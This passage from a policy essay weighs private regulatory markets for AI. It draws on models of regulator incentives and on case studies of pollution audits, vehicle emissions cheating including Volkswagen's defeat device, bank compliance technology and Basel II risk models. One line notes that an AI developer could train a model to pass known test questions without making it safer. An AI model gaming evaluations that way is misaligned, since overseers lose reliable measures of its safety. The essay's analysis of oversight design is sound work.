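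This could make it expensive to reward better detection. Tools B and C from the earlier example have detection rates of 50% and 80%. If companies paid the same fee for either, Tool B would be $6,000 more profitable per company because it costs that much less. To make Tool C the more profitable choice, the government would have to pay more than $6,000/0.75 = $8,000 per company on top of the fee, and $8,000 is the full cost of Tool C.

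The threshold also explains one of the simulation results. In the 2024 version of *Both eyes open*, turning 20% of the payment into a bounty ruins the scheme, but turning 10% does little harm. The government has 1.2 to spend, so a 20% bounty leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, just under the threshold of 1, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08. A government with more money could presumably include a larger bounty.

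Bova and colleagues compare private regulators with a public one that always catches 60% of unsafe companies. The public regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour because it never lapses into low quality. But it slows companies down even when faster progress would be worth the risk, whereas private regulators stop investing if good tools don't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the private market when nobody knows how risky the technology is. But they give both kinds of regulator the same detection rate, so the comparison can't show which would invent the better test.

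The model also does not show what competition for clients would do. Companies in it do not shop around for a regulator, and the paper explicitly leaves out what determines competition. Cutting the number of regulators from 50 to about 10 has no effect on the results. Cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakens the benefit of vigilant payments, which is discouraging for frontier AI because it has so few developers.

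### Who pays, and who notices a missed fault

In Bova and colleagues' model, the government pays private regulators. Companies pay them in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, and typically in the recent American proposals that AI Frontiers criticises. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to a regulator that is likely to judge them favourably. If a lenient regulator could charge an extra 0.5, the gap in profit would widen to 1.5, and a government payment of 1.2 would no longer close it.

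The threat of losing its licence could partly substitute for paying a private regulator to be vigilant, since a regulator without a licence loses all its future profits. But Clark and Hadfield want private regulators to compete on cost, and the harder they compete, the smaller those profits are. Strong price competition could therefore weaken the government's main threat against a bad regulator.

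Bounties fail in the model because companies can see how hard their regulator is looking. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has properly removed people's data from a trained AI system, and there neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. If companies could not tell which regulators were good, some would take a chance, and a bounty might pay. With a bounty of 3, a high-quality regulator would break even if about 56% of its clients were unsafe. A bounty of 10 would bring that down to about 17%. Good regulators would still need a steady supply of unsafe companies, though. In practice, a company that stays with the same regulator for years will probably learn what it tends to miss. (Bug bounties avoid much of this problem, because companies offer them voluntarily and rarely face punishment for what the searchers find.)

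Planting faults is one way around this problem, because it gives regulators something to find however well companies behave. If the government planted one fault per company and paid g for finding it, a high-quality regulator would earn −1 + 0.6g. A low-quality regulator that found none would earn 0, so the high-quality regulator would earn more at any payment above 1.67. But if the low-quality regulator found 50% of the planted faults, the payment would have to exceed 10, because the high-quality regulator would find only 60%. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones.

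Vigilant payments depend on the government discovering what regulators miss, and Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed case with probability d. A low-quality regulator that catches nobody then keeps its payment with probability 1 − d, so the threshold becomes g > 1/d. The government must pay more than 2 if it discovers half of the missed cases, and more than 10 if it discovers one in ten. A payment of 1.2 works only if it discovers over 83%. A discovery rate that high may be realistic for road accidents, but not for biological weapons.

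Later papers examine other ways to tell good regulators from bad ones. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) finds that some safe development can emerge if governments recognise and reward good regulators, as long as the AI is not too risky for its users. It can also emerge if users trust AI only when its regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) considers how users would know this, and adds commentators who can act as watchdogs over the regulators. Journalists might well expose a regulator whose clients' cars keep crashing, but they would struggle to assess a confidential test for weapons risk. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead studies how often users should monitor AI systems themselves, and does not model regulators' choices.

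*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a system that needs no government check. Auditors vote on whether an add-on for a language model is safe, and those who lose the vote forfeit part of a deposit. In a simulation of 600 rounds with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, fully honest auditors' holdings grew from 100 tokens to 189, while the malicious auditors lost nearly everything. This seems a good way to punish dishonesty if most auditors are honest. But it could also punish invention, because an auditor whose new method found a fault everyone else had missed would lose the vote and part of its deposit.

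*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a second auditor with the same access could repeat the work. But it lists this kind of inspection, along with measures of audit quality that are hard to game, among the things policy researchers still need to work out.

### Inventions that rivals copy and targets evade

In *Both eyes open*, a regulator can have a 60% detection rate without inventing anything, as long as it is willing to lose 1 per company. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), by the same researchers, comes somewhat closer to modeling invention, because the detection rate depends on continued investment in more sensitive tests. But in the simplest case, it treats developing these tests as standard work for a large research team, with fairly consistent results. Imperfect checks also remain difficult to model, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*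 (2026) leaves "noisy or partial verification" to future research.

Research often fails, so the earnings from a success have to cover the failed attempts too. Suppose ten private regulators have ten clients each, and a better method would earn a regulator 0.2 per client each year, or 2 a year in total. If each attempt to invent the method costs 5 and one in four succeeds, a success costs 20 on average. One regulator would need ten years to recover that, while all ten using the method would together recover it in one year. But if rivals can copy the method for free, each regulator would rather wait for another to invent it, and perhaps none will invent it.

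Economists call this a problem of appropriability, or how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep. Hart and colleagues use λ to represent it for public employees, but they assume that a private owner can stop the government from using an idea without the owner's participation. A private regulator would often have less control. Its clients would see many of its tests, its staff could join competitors, and the government would need to understand the method before licensing it. If copying leaves the regulator with a fraction a of the value, it has a stronger reason than a public employee to improve detection only if s × a is greater than λ. If s and a are both ½, λ must be below ¼.

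*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds a similar problem with insurers, in a model of businesses that keep human skills in reserve in case AI fails. An insurer's audit could help a competent business prove itself to customers, but the insurer does not receive that benefit, so it audits too little. Under AI Frontiers' proposal for mandatory liability insurance, insurers might therefore invest too little in detection if others received much of the benefit. *Insuring the Fallback* suggests that insurers could publish their auditing standards and charge for the value of certification.

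Evasion hurts both the inventor of a new method and the public, whereas copying at least helps the public because more regulators then use the better method. The carmakers that programmed their cars to detect an emissions test made the test less useful to everyone, and an AI developer could train a model to pass a known set of questions without making it any safer. A patent would protect a new test from rivals, but it would also publish the details that the companies being tested need to evade it. Keeping the test secret protects against both copying and evasion, but makes it harder for the government or a second regulator to check that the test works.

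Regulated companies have no reason to defeat software that only lowers their compliance costs, so it can keep earning money for years, even though rivals can copy it. A detection method might take two years to develop and lose most of its value within one as companies learn to evade it. Private regulators would therefore have reason to invest more in cheaper compliance, even if they were equally good at inventing both. The government could correct this by paying for detection research directly and giving the results to every regulator.

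## Field studies of private pollution and vehicle inspectors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. Drivers in New York State choose the private garage that tests their car's emissions. Researchers have measured these inspectors' honesty and how it varies with payment and competition. Neither arrangement was designed to encourage better ways of measuring pollution. However, the history of on-road emissions testing, which exposed Volkswagen's cheating in 2015, shows where one better method came from.

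### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports the readings to the state pollution board. Auditors need technical qualifications, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for filing a false report. But each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements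 and made up the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test new rules on about half of all 473 plants that needed a private audit in two industrial regions, choosing the plants at random. These plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. In the first year, a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

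Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the board without looking suspiciously good. The table combines all the pollutants.

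| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap between the two | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Approximate detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The detection rate here is the auditors' figure divided by the back-checkers' figure. It is approximate because pollution varies from day to day and auditors may sometimes have reported a violation that the back-check did not find. Still, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

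This required no new instrument, since auditors and back-checkers used the same measuring technology and standard procedures. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied when auditing under the new rules. The higher fee added about $420 per audit, and the back-checks cost extra. Where overseers have poor incentives, a government may therefore gain more by changing who chooses and pays them than by waiting for better tools.

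Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Back-checks may also have worked by themselves. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a recent back-check on one of their clients, probably because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even before the reform, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep most auditors honest.

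Back-checks like these can catch auditors who lie or don't take measurements, but they can't detect pollution that the standard method misses, because the back-checkers use that method too. They might also discourage better methods, since an auditor with a more sensitive instrument could have produced readings further from the back-checks and lost up to 17,500 rupees per audit. A government that wanted private regulators to invent better tests would need back-checks more thorough than the tests, at least on a small sample.

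More honest auditing also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board threatened closure or ordered a utility disconnection in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. So better detection seems to have reduced pollution mainly where punishment was likely.

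The size of the fall in pollution is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

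### Vehicle inspectors in New York

New York State fixes the price of an emissions test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot undercut one another. But most of them also repair cars, so they want customers to come back. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that a failed test made owners 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

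Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor let through slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor seems to have had about three times the average effect. They estimate that competition caused at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

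Several comparisons suggest that garages used leniency to compete for customers. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

The best evidence concerns a way to cheat on New York's inspections of newer cars. Inspectors read the car's diagnostic computer, which is harder to fool than an exhaust probe, but a mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the computer's memory just before the test. The computer then needs a good deal of driving to repeat its self-checks, and the inspection shows how many are unfinished. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unfinished checks, while later models could have only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the 1996 to 2000 cars by about 0.25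 percentage points but had almost no effect on later models. The stricter technical rule therefore seems to have prevented competition from increasing this kind of cheating.

Mechanics also found that they could plug the test equipment into a clean car of the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta passed 1,400 faulty vehicles this way in five months. Bennett and colleagues write that competition led firms to "innovate with new techniques for test manipulation". New York required garages to use the better test; they did not adopt it to win customers. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same test one of its main conditions for letting Missouri hand testing over to private garages.

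Nearby competitors increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. This is a bad sign for regulatory markets, which rely on new firms to bring better methods. However, new garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, and by these estimates they were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more competitors nearby.

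Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open and busy areas may differ in unmeasured ways. Their study also cannot show whether private regulators would invent better tests, because the state prescribed the test and a garage could not charge more for a better one. The researchers suggest that fixed prices may even have encouraged cheating by removing honest ways to compete. But in Gujarat, where plants and auditors could negotiate prices, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

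### The equipment that exposed Volkswagen

In the mid-1990s, regulators tested cars mainly in laboratories, with the wheels turning on rollers. Leo Breton, who supervised such tests at an EPA laboratory in Virginia, wondered whether they resembled real driving. In 1995, he built ROVER, a device to measure a car's emissions on the road, with a flow meter on the exhaust pipe and other instruments on the back seat. Breton recalled in Maryland Today's *Smoked Out* that nobody had asked for it.

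Some of the companies that regulators were supposed to check had measured emissions on board vehicles before the EPA had ROVER. Gautam, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluation of Mobile Monitoring Technologies for Heavy-Duty Diesel-Powered Vehicle Emissions*, list on-board measurements by Caterpillar in 1982, General Motors in 1993 and Ford in 1994. Breton (2016), in *Thinking Off-Cycle About the Future of PEMS*, nevertheless remembers 1995 as a time when no equipment for road testing was available.

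Miller (2018), in *The Democratization of Vehicle Emissions Testing*, credits ROVER with leading to a $1 billion penalty for makers of heavy diesel engines. Six manufacturers settled with the US government in 1998, and to meet the terms they paid West Virginia University to evaluate the available equipment and assemble a better system. On the standard laboratory test, the university's system came within 0.5% of the laboratory's figure for nitrogen oxides, while ROVER differed by as much as 7.9%. In the 30-second measurements that the settlements also required, the university's system was off by at most 7.8% and ROVER by at most 11.2%. A public university made this improvement with money that regulated companies had to spend.

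Private firms turned portable emissions measurement into a commercial product. David Miller and Michal Vojtisek-Lom patented a device that Clean Air Technologies International brought to market in 1999. Miller, who has an interest in this history, describes it as the first mass-produced portable unit. Another company, Sensors, Inc., released one in 2002 that used the EPA's patent. The EPA later required engine makers to test vehicles in use, which created demand for the equipment. Even so, *Simultaneous Evaluation of Multiple PEMS Using an Engine Dynamometer Emissions Test Cell* (McConnell, 2007) found only one commercial unit in wide use, the one from Sensors. Miller blames the shortage of suppliers on US rules that specified the equipment in detail, and expects more competition and lower costs where rules specify the result. His view supports Hadfield and Clark's preference for regulating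 outcomes.

The tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. The ICCT planned to use cars sold in the United States as proof. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that representatives of Horiba, a private instrument maker, made the first contact with West Virginia University. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

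Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) and their colleagues used this money to test two Volkswagens and a BMW in California with a portable Horiba unit. Both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides when California's regulator tested them on rollers in its laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The regulator investigated the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test. West Virginia University (2019) says that luck played a major part in these events.

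The researchers used Horiba's unit, not ROVER as Breton told E&E News, though Miller describes equipment of that standard as based on the ROVER patent. A public employee therefore contributed a good deal to the method, while a private company built the instrument and helped start the project. A non-profit paid for the tests, and a state regulator acted on them. Carmakers did not choose or pay any of the people who discovered the problem.

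This history counts against Hadfield and Clark's claim that the public sector is not good at this kind of innovation. However, it is only one case, and a famous success is easier to remember than public laboratories that invented nothing. Breton also built ROVER out of curiosity, which a government can hardly rely on. This history cannot show how quickly private regulators would have invented road testing if they had needed it to keep a licence.

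The long delay before anyone caught Volkswagen matters at least as much as who invented the equipment. ROVER existed 18 years before the West Virginia tests, and commercial units existed 14 years before them. Miller argues that oversight weakened around 2009, when money from the earlier settlements began to run out and the recession hit budgets. This supports Hadfield and Clark's worry about relying on public money, but the equipment had been invented long before anyone used it on these cars.

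### What European authorities tested

A European Parliament inquiry (2017) noted that most diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen dioxide on the road than in approval tests. The European Commission and national governments had known of a gap for more than a decade, according to L24's *Car emissions*, yet national authorities ran only the standard approval tests, and none looked for defeat devices.

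Testers in Europe were using portable equipment too. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data to cover 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres of driving. The European data came from third parties, all but one of which belonged to the group working on Europe's new road-testing rules. Some of the people working on the rules could therefore already see how these cars performed on the road.

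Private testing firms carried out many of the approval tests, and carmakers could choose among them. It is unclear whether anyone ever hired these firms to look for cheating. If their contracts covered only the standard test, as seems likely, a firm that developed a good road test would have struggled to sell it, because approval did not require one and carmakers had little reason to pay for a test that could reveal high emissions. A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* found that fiercer competition led carmakers to cheat more on emissions, so the carmakers facing the most competition may have been the least willing to buy such a test.

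Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that this was not a regulatory market, because European approval depended on passing a prescribed test, not on what cars emitted in ordinary driving. But even a government that set a limit for ordinary driving could not know whether a private regulator had failed unless it measured emissions on the road or paid someone independent to do so.

Road testing spread after the scandal. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes how West Virginia University's laboratory later tested five Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, both on rollers and on the road. The European Union adopted its first package of road-testing rules in March 2016, and the European Parliament (2017) called for the swift adoption of further packages covering a wide range of driving conditions. By 2018, according to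 Miller, several companies, including Miller's own, had developed smaller testing devices. These devices might lead to more road tests because they make each test cheaper, but the companies developed them for a market that new rules had greatly enlarged.

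## Compliance technology in finance

Banks and brokers have bought a lot of compliance technology since the 2008 financial crisis. *RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that financial firms spent over $30 billion on it in 2020 and would spend more than $130 billion in 2025. Vendors had paying customers, as private regulators of AI would, so their inventions give some idea of what a regulatory market might produce.

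### What financial firms buy

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required banks to run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Banks also had to report much more about their risks and derivatives trades. They wanted software to do this work, and vendors supplied it. Hadfield and Clark observe that this software mostly automated existing rules.

Hadfield and Clark want to give vendors the larger task of working out how to achieve an outcome that the government sets. For example, a private regulator might have to prevent banks from harming customers when they analyse customer data with machine learning. It could prescribe a technique, such as adding random noise to the data so that nobody can identify an individual. Or it could let banks propose their own techniques, which it would then test.

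A vendor that only automates a rule cannot find harm that the rule overlooks, so the larger task would remove a limit on what vendors invent. But the bank would still be the customer. RegTech vendors were already legally free to sell banks better ways to find wrongdoing, and they did so where wrongdoing cost the banks money, as card fraud does.

### A rule about customers' assets

Charoenwong and colleagues studied what happened when a new rule pushed some American broker-dealers to buy compliance technology. Broker-dealers trade securities for themselves and their customers. About 5% of them are "carrying" firms, which hold their customers' money and securities, while the rest pass these to another firm.

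After several large Ponzi schemes and the failure of the broker MF Global, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its Rule 17a-5. From 2014, managers of carrying broker-dealers had to state that their internal controls would prevent or promptly detect breaches of rules that require a firm to hold enough capital and keep customers' assets separate from its own. Other broker-dealers did not have to make this statement, so Charoenwong and colleagues could compare the two groups from 2010 to 2017, adjusting for differences in size, location and staff.

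| | Change at carrying firms, compared with other broker-dealers |
|---|---|
| Chance of adopting a central business system for the first time | Up 16 percentage points |
| Number of servers | Up about 19% |
| IT budget | Up about 24% |
| Yearly profit as a share of earlier capital | Down 14 percentage points |
| Chance of a customer complaint in a given year | Down 4.4 percentage points |
| Chance of customer-reported misconduct in a given year | Down 3.6 percentage points |

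The central business system, called enterprise resource planning software, combines a firm's accounts, operations and staff records. Profit fell by about a third of its average before the rule. The falls in complaints and misconduct also look large compared with the rates for all broker-dealers, of which only 9.9% received a complaint in a given year and 7.5% had a case of customer-reported misconduct. But carrying firms are bigger than the others and probably had higher rates to begin with.

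The SEC wanted to protect customers' assets, but the study does not measure whether those assets became safer. Most complaints were about salespeople's conduct, such as recommending unsuitable investments or misrepresenting them. About 10% mentioned fraud, theft, forgery or unauthorised dealing. Those complaints are probably the closest to the SEC's concern, and they did not fall. Failures like MF Global's are also rare, so even a very effective rule might not visibly reduce them within a few years.

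Complaints seem to have fallen as a side effect. Suppose a central system costs $1 million, and a tool for monitoring salespeople's messages costs another $500,000 but works only with the system. If the tool is worth $1.2 million to the firm, the firm won't spend $1.5 million to get it. But if the firm has to buy the system anyway, it can add the tool for $500,000, which is less than the tool is worth. Carrying firms did buy more software for managing communications and customer relationships after the rule changed.

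Charoenwong and colleagues found little sign that regulators or auditors had started watching carrying firms more closely, which could also have reduced complaints. Complaints reported by regulators did not change, and the fall in complaints did not depend on how far a firm was from its auditor. When the COVID-19 pandemic sent salespeople home, firms with better technology received fewer complaints. But attention is hard to measure, and the researchers accept that it may have played some part.

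This is fairly good evidence that compulsory spending on technology can improve detection, even of misconduct that the rule did not cover. It is weaker evidence about invention, because the firms mostly bought types of software that already existed. It also suggests that they would not have bought the technology just to catch misconduct, since at smaller firms the increase in IT spending was more than ten times what they saved in damages from complaints.

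The rule hurt smaller firms most. IT budgets rose by nearly 29% at firms outside the largest tenth. At the largest firms they rose by 4%, which was not statistically significant. Large firms that already had good technology became about twice as likely to acquire another firm in 2014. The number of carrying firms fell, and the market became more concentrated in the counties where those firms employed the most people.

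A regulatory market might reduce this burden, because a private regulator could build one system and spread the cost across many small clients, instead of each company having to buy its own. But if each company still faced large fixed compliance costs, small AI companies might sell themselves to larger ones. Private regulators would then have fewer clients to compete for and more to lose by offending any of them.

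### Card fraud and money laundering

Banks look for both card fraud and money laundering in their customers' payments, but they have very different reasons to find them. In the United States, the law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments to $50, so the bank or the merchant bears most of the loss. Blocking an honest payment also costs the bank a fee and annoys the customer. A bank will therefore pay for a tool that either catches more fraud or raises fewer false alarms. HNC Software, a Californian company, began selling an early one, Falcon, in 1992. It used neural networks to spot suspicious card payments.

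A bank that misses money laundering usually loses nothing at first and may even earn fees from the launderer. It looks for laundering mainly because the law requires it to and may punish it for failing. Banks have traditionally used fixed rules, such as flagging a customer who makes several deposits just below the size the bank must report.

*Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, estimates that 90% to 95% of the alerts these rules produce are false. The estimate comes partly from Oracle, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in making older systems look bad. BIS also estimates that criminals launder $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year and that authorities seize only about 1% of it. Financial institutions' compliance costs rose from about $214 billion in 2020 to $274 billion in 2022.

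Banks have good reason to want fewer false alarms. According to BIS, a director of one large bank told a supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the profit from an ordinary customer. If a bank receives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real, a tool that removes three-quarters of the 950 false alarms leaves about 288 alerts to review, 71% fewer. The bank would pay for this tool even though it finds no additional launderers. If another tool found 25 more launderers, the public would benefit, but the bank would have more cases to investigate and might lose 25 paying customers.

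Large penalties can make detection worth paying for, but they may come late. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offences in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Its monitoring programme barely changed from 2014 to 2022, and executives held the budget flat while profits grew. The bank could have done better without a new invention by applying ordinary monitoring to far more of its transactions.

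The threat of a penalty can also misdirect banks' efforts. BIS describes banks that protect themselves by reporting too many transactions, which wastes investigators' time, or by closing the accounts of customers who seem risky. A bank can more easily show a supervisor that it filed thousands of reports than that it found most of the launderers.

Incentives only partly explain why banks have made faster progress on detecting card fraud than money laundering. Cardholders usually complain when they see a payment they did not make, so banks soon learn which payments were fraudulent and can use them to train better models. Banks get no such complaints about a successfully laundered deposit, so even a bank that cared equally about both crimes would probably have made faster progress on card fraud. AI overseers have the same difficulty learning to detect harms that nobody reports.

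### Tests of better laundering detection

In Project Aurora, BIS tested how much better money laundering detection could be. Its researchers created artificial payment records and hid laundering schemes in them, so they knew what each method missed. The records covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers compared fixed rules with four machine learning models, running each method first on the payments of one institution at a time, then on a whole country's, and finally on those of all six countries.

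Fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone, while machine learning found more than twice as many. The best model, which analysed the network of payments between accounts, found about 80% when it could see payments across borders. It also produced about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules when institutions worked alone, and about 75% fewer when it could see payments nationwide.

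A bank could improve detection considerably by buying a better model, but to get the full gain it would have to combine its data with other banks' data. Launderers pass money through several institutions because each one sees only part of the chain. Privacy law makes it hard for banks to share data, so BIS also tested ways of analysing it in protected form. BIS first tried encrypting all the data in a form that a computer could analyse without decrypting it, but the files were too large to handle. It then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. Some of these arrangements still found up to three times as much laundering as fixed rules at separate institutions.

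A private regulator with several banks as clients could combine their data, which is a point in favour of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. But competition would split the data among regulators, whereas a single public system would keep it together. If five private regulators each oversaw a fifth of the banks, two randomly chosen banks would share a regulator only one time in five, and three only one time in 25. Any single regulator would therefore usually struggle to follow a launderer who moved money through three banks. The regulators could share data, but each would have a commercial reason to withhold its own.

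Aurora's results probably overstate what a real bank would achieve. The researchers assumed that launderers' methods stay the same, but real launderers change them to avoid detection. They also chose which schemes to hide, so the test could not include schemes that nobody has discovered.

*Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS and the Bank of England, tested models on new laundering schemes more directly, by leaving three of the ten types of scheme out of their training. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million payments to find out whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all the banks, could help the banks find criminals.

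The banks alone found 44% of the criminal accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. With the payment system's help, the banks found 12% more, which would raise their share to about 49%. For the unfamiliar schemes, they found 26% more. Every method flagged the same number of accounts, so each extra criminal account found meant one fewer false alarm.

These gains are much smaller than Aurora's. One likely reason is that Aurora's headline results compare new models and shared data with old-fashioned rules, while Hertha mainly measured the value of the wider view. Even Hertha's test may have been too easy. About 1% of its accounts were criminal and each method flagged 1% of accounts, so when the banks found 44% of the criminal accounts, about 44% of their flags were correct. In real monitoring, perhaps 5% to 10% of alerts are correct, although that estimate is for alerts rather than accounts.

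Both projects suggest that AI can improve detection, but neither tested whether the tools banks now use have done so. BIS's *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, describes real-world trials as the next phase. Hertha's models did far worse without confirmed past cases to learn from. To improve detection, a bank would therefore need the authorities to tell it which of its reports led to real criminals.

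In the meantime, vendors can more easily sell AI that handles alerts cheaply than AI that improves detection. A bank can tell within weeks whether a tool has cut the hours its staff spend on alerts, but it can't easily tell whether a tool has raised its detection rate, because it doesn't know how many launderers it misses. Even a bank that wants better detection might therefore buy the tool with the clearer savings. A government could help by running tests like Aurora and Hertha on products for sale and publishing the results.

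### Banks' own risk models

Basel II, a set of international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007, gave private firms a task closer to the larger one Hadfield and Clark have in mind. Regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, against riskier loans. The traditional approach treated nearly all unsecured loans to companies as equally risky. Under Basel II, a bank could instead build its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and use the estimates to work out how much capital it needed. Regulators also hoped this would encourage banks to measure risk better.

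A supervisor had to approve each model a bank used to predict defaults, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and correct it if its predictions did not match actual defaults.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined how well this worked at the 45 German banks that chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same banks estimated default risk both for loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they needed and for loans where it made no difference. The table compares these two kinds of loans from 2008 to 2012.

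| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where the estimates did not affect capital, they were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that. Where low estimates saved the banks capital, they were too low in all five years. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. A recession cannot easily explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

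Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower, even though both banks were predicting whether the same company would default in the same year. The underestimates were larger at banks with little spare capital, which had the most to gain from them.

Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the calculation had used actual default rates. The errors were worst for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, but about 0.53% did. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, the banks had to hold €1.90 of capital, but actual default rates implied €6.10.

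The models that affected capital were nevertheless slightly better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of all of them. If three companies have a 1%, 2% and 4% chance of default, a model that predicts 0.5%, 1% and 2% puts them in the right order but underestimates each risk by half. A bank can use this ranking to decide whom to lend to, but a regulator needs the estimates themselves to be accurate. Basel II may therefore have encouraged technology that was better for banks but gave regulators a worse measure of risk.

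Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when those estimates began to affect capital. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform. Banks may have stopped including bad news that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as a loan officer's doubts about its managers. A supervisor who checked only the model would struggle to notice the omission.

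This result is discouraging for regulatory markets. Defaults are much easier to count than most harms from AI, and supervisors could compare them with the banks' predictions each year, yet the predictions stayed too low for five years. If governments struggled to correct these predictions, they would probably struggle more to correct a private regulator's estimate of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

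Hadfield and Clark could reply that the banks were measuring their own risk, whereas a private regulator would be independent. That would help if the regulator could give banks unwelcome estimates without losing their business. But a bank that could choose its regulator would save money by hiring one with optimistic models. Simpler rules that give banks less discretion might work better, as Behn and colleagues conclude, but they would also leave less room for invention.

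The reform also favoured large banks, because smaller ones could not afford the systems it required. The banks that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9% compared with the others. Together with the case of the American broker-dealers, this suggests that complicated compliance technology tends to help big firms grow at the expense of small ones.

### What supervisors have built

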